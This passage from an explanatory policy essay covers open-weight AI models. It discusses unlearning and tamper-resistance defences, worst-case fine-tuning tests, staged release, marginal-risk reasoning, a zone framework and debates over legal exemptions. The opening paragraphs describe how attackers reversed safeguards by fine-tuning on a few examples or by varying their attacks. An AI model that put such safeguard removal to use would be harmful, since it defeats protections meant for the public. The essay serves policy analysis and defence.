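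Methods that add protection after training have done worse. With "unlearning", developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have reversed leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. Other researchers train models to resist harmful fine-tuning. Some of these defences held for thousands of steps in their inventors' tests, but other researchers then broke them by changing the attack slightly. Researchers have also begun to work on keeping dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release, but they have done this only at small scale.

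A developer can at least test how dangerous a model would be with its safeguards removed. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that the fine-tuned model was less capable than its own closed model o3, and at most slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it published the method so that others could repeat the test. Testing only the model as released would understate the danger, because the safeguards widen the gap between what it does for an ordinary user and what an attacker can get from it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger.

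Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare before its weights are public. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the earlier stages, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model or fixed a problem. It lost that control when it published the weights, so staging helps only if defenders use the delay. Z.AI hasn't shown how many problems the process caught.

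### How much difference does one more model make?

NTIA's 2024 report popularised marginal risk as a test in American policy. Marginal risk is the danger that open weights add compared with closed models and other existing technology. If a model provides only information that is already in a library book, publishing it adds little risk, even if the subject is alarming. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act.

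President Biden ordered the NTIA report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. But one concern NTIA raised in it still holds. Evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after somebody has developed or released the dangerous model, which is too late when the weights are open.

The test has another weakness, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Every developer can honestly call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the danger has risen by 63%. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A regulator could do this better by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, since developers have a reason to choose recent releases as the baseline to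 make their own contribution look small.

A framework published in November 2026 sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model fully, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend a red one. Under the framework, an open-weight model should reach each limit at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer gives up control at release. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, while those far behind would need only light checks.

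Encouragingly, a company that publishes leading open models helped write this framework. But it is voluntary, and developers have a commercial interest in how they classify their own models. The framework also covers only models near the frontier. The important models for sexual imagery, the harm with the best evidence, are years behind the frontier and would need almost no scrutiny.

### Should open developers get special treatment?

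*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that developers should not be exempt from legal requirements because they release their models openly. Atkinson considers copying books unlawfully or exposing private data no better when the resulting model is free, and he finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. He would exempt only non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. He used to be a lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit open-model developer that he criticises, so he has first-hand knowledge of how such a developer works.

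His argument is strong against a general exemption, particularly for large companies that use openness as a business strategy. It is weaker against the AI Act, which keeps the copyright duties for open models and mainly exempts them from paperwork. Outsiders can also examine open weights in ways they can't examine a closed model, so some of that paperwork is less necessary. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion is broader and may leave a person injured by a hobbyist's model with nobody to claim from. But if the EU made hobbyists liable without fault, many would probably stop publishing, including those whose models do no harm.

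Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, also opposes restrictions, arguing that activists under authoritarian rule need models that no host can monitor. He writes in the Journal of Democracy that hosted models usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. He has seen activists build tools for organising protests more safely and for communicating when the internet goes down. He admits that the small models that run on a phone aren't yet powerful enough for this work. Activists therefore need larger models, which are more likely to face duties before release.

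Some of those duties would not hurt them. A protester in Tehran might wait a few weeks longer for a model if its developer tests it for hacking ability or removes texts about pathogens from its training data, but would lose nothing else. An identity check before download is much more dangerous, because the secret police would want a list of people who downloaded a model. The Commission's guidelines would allow an open-source developer to keep one.
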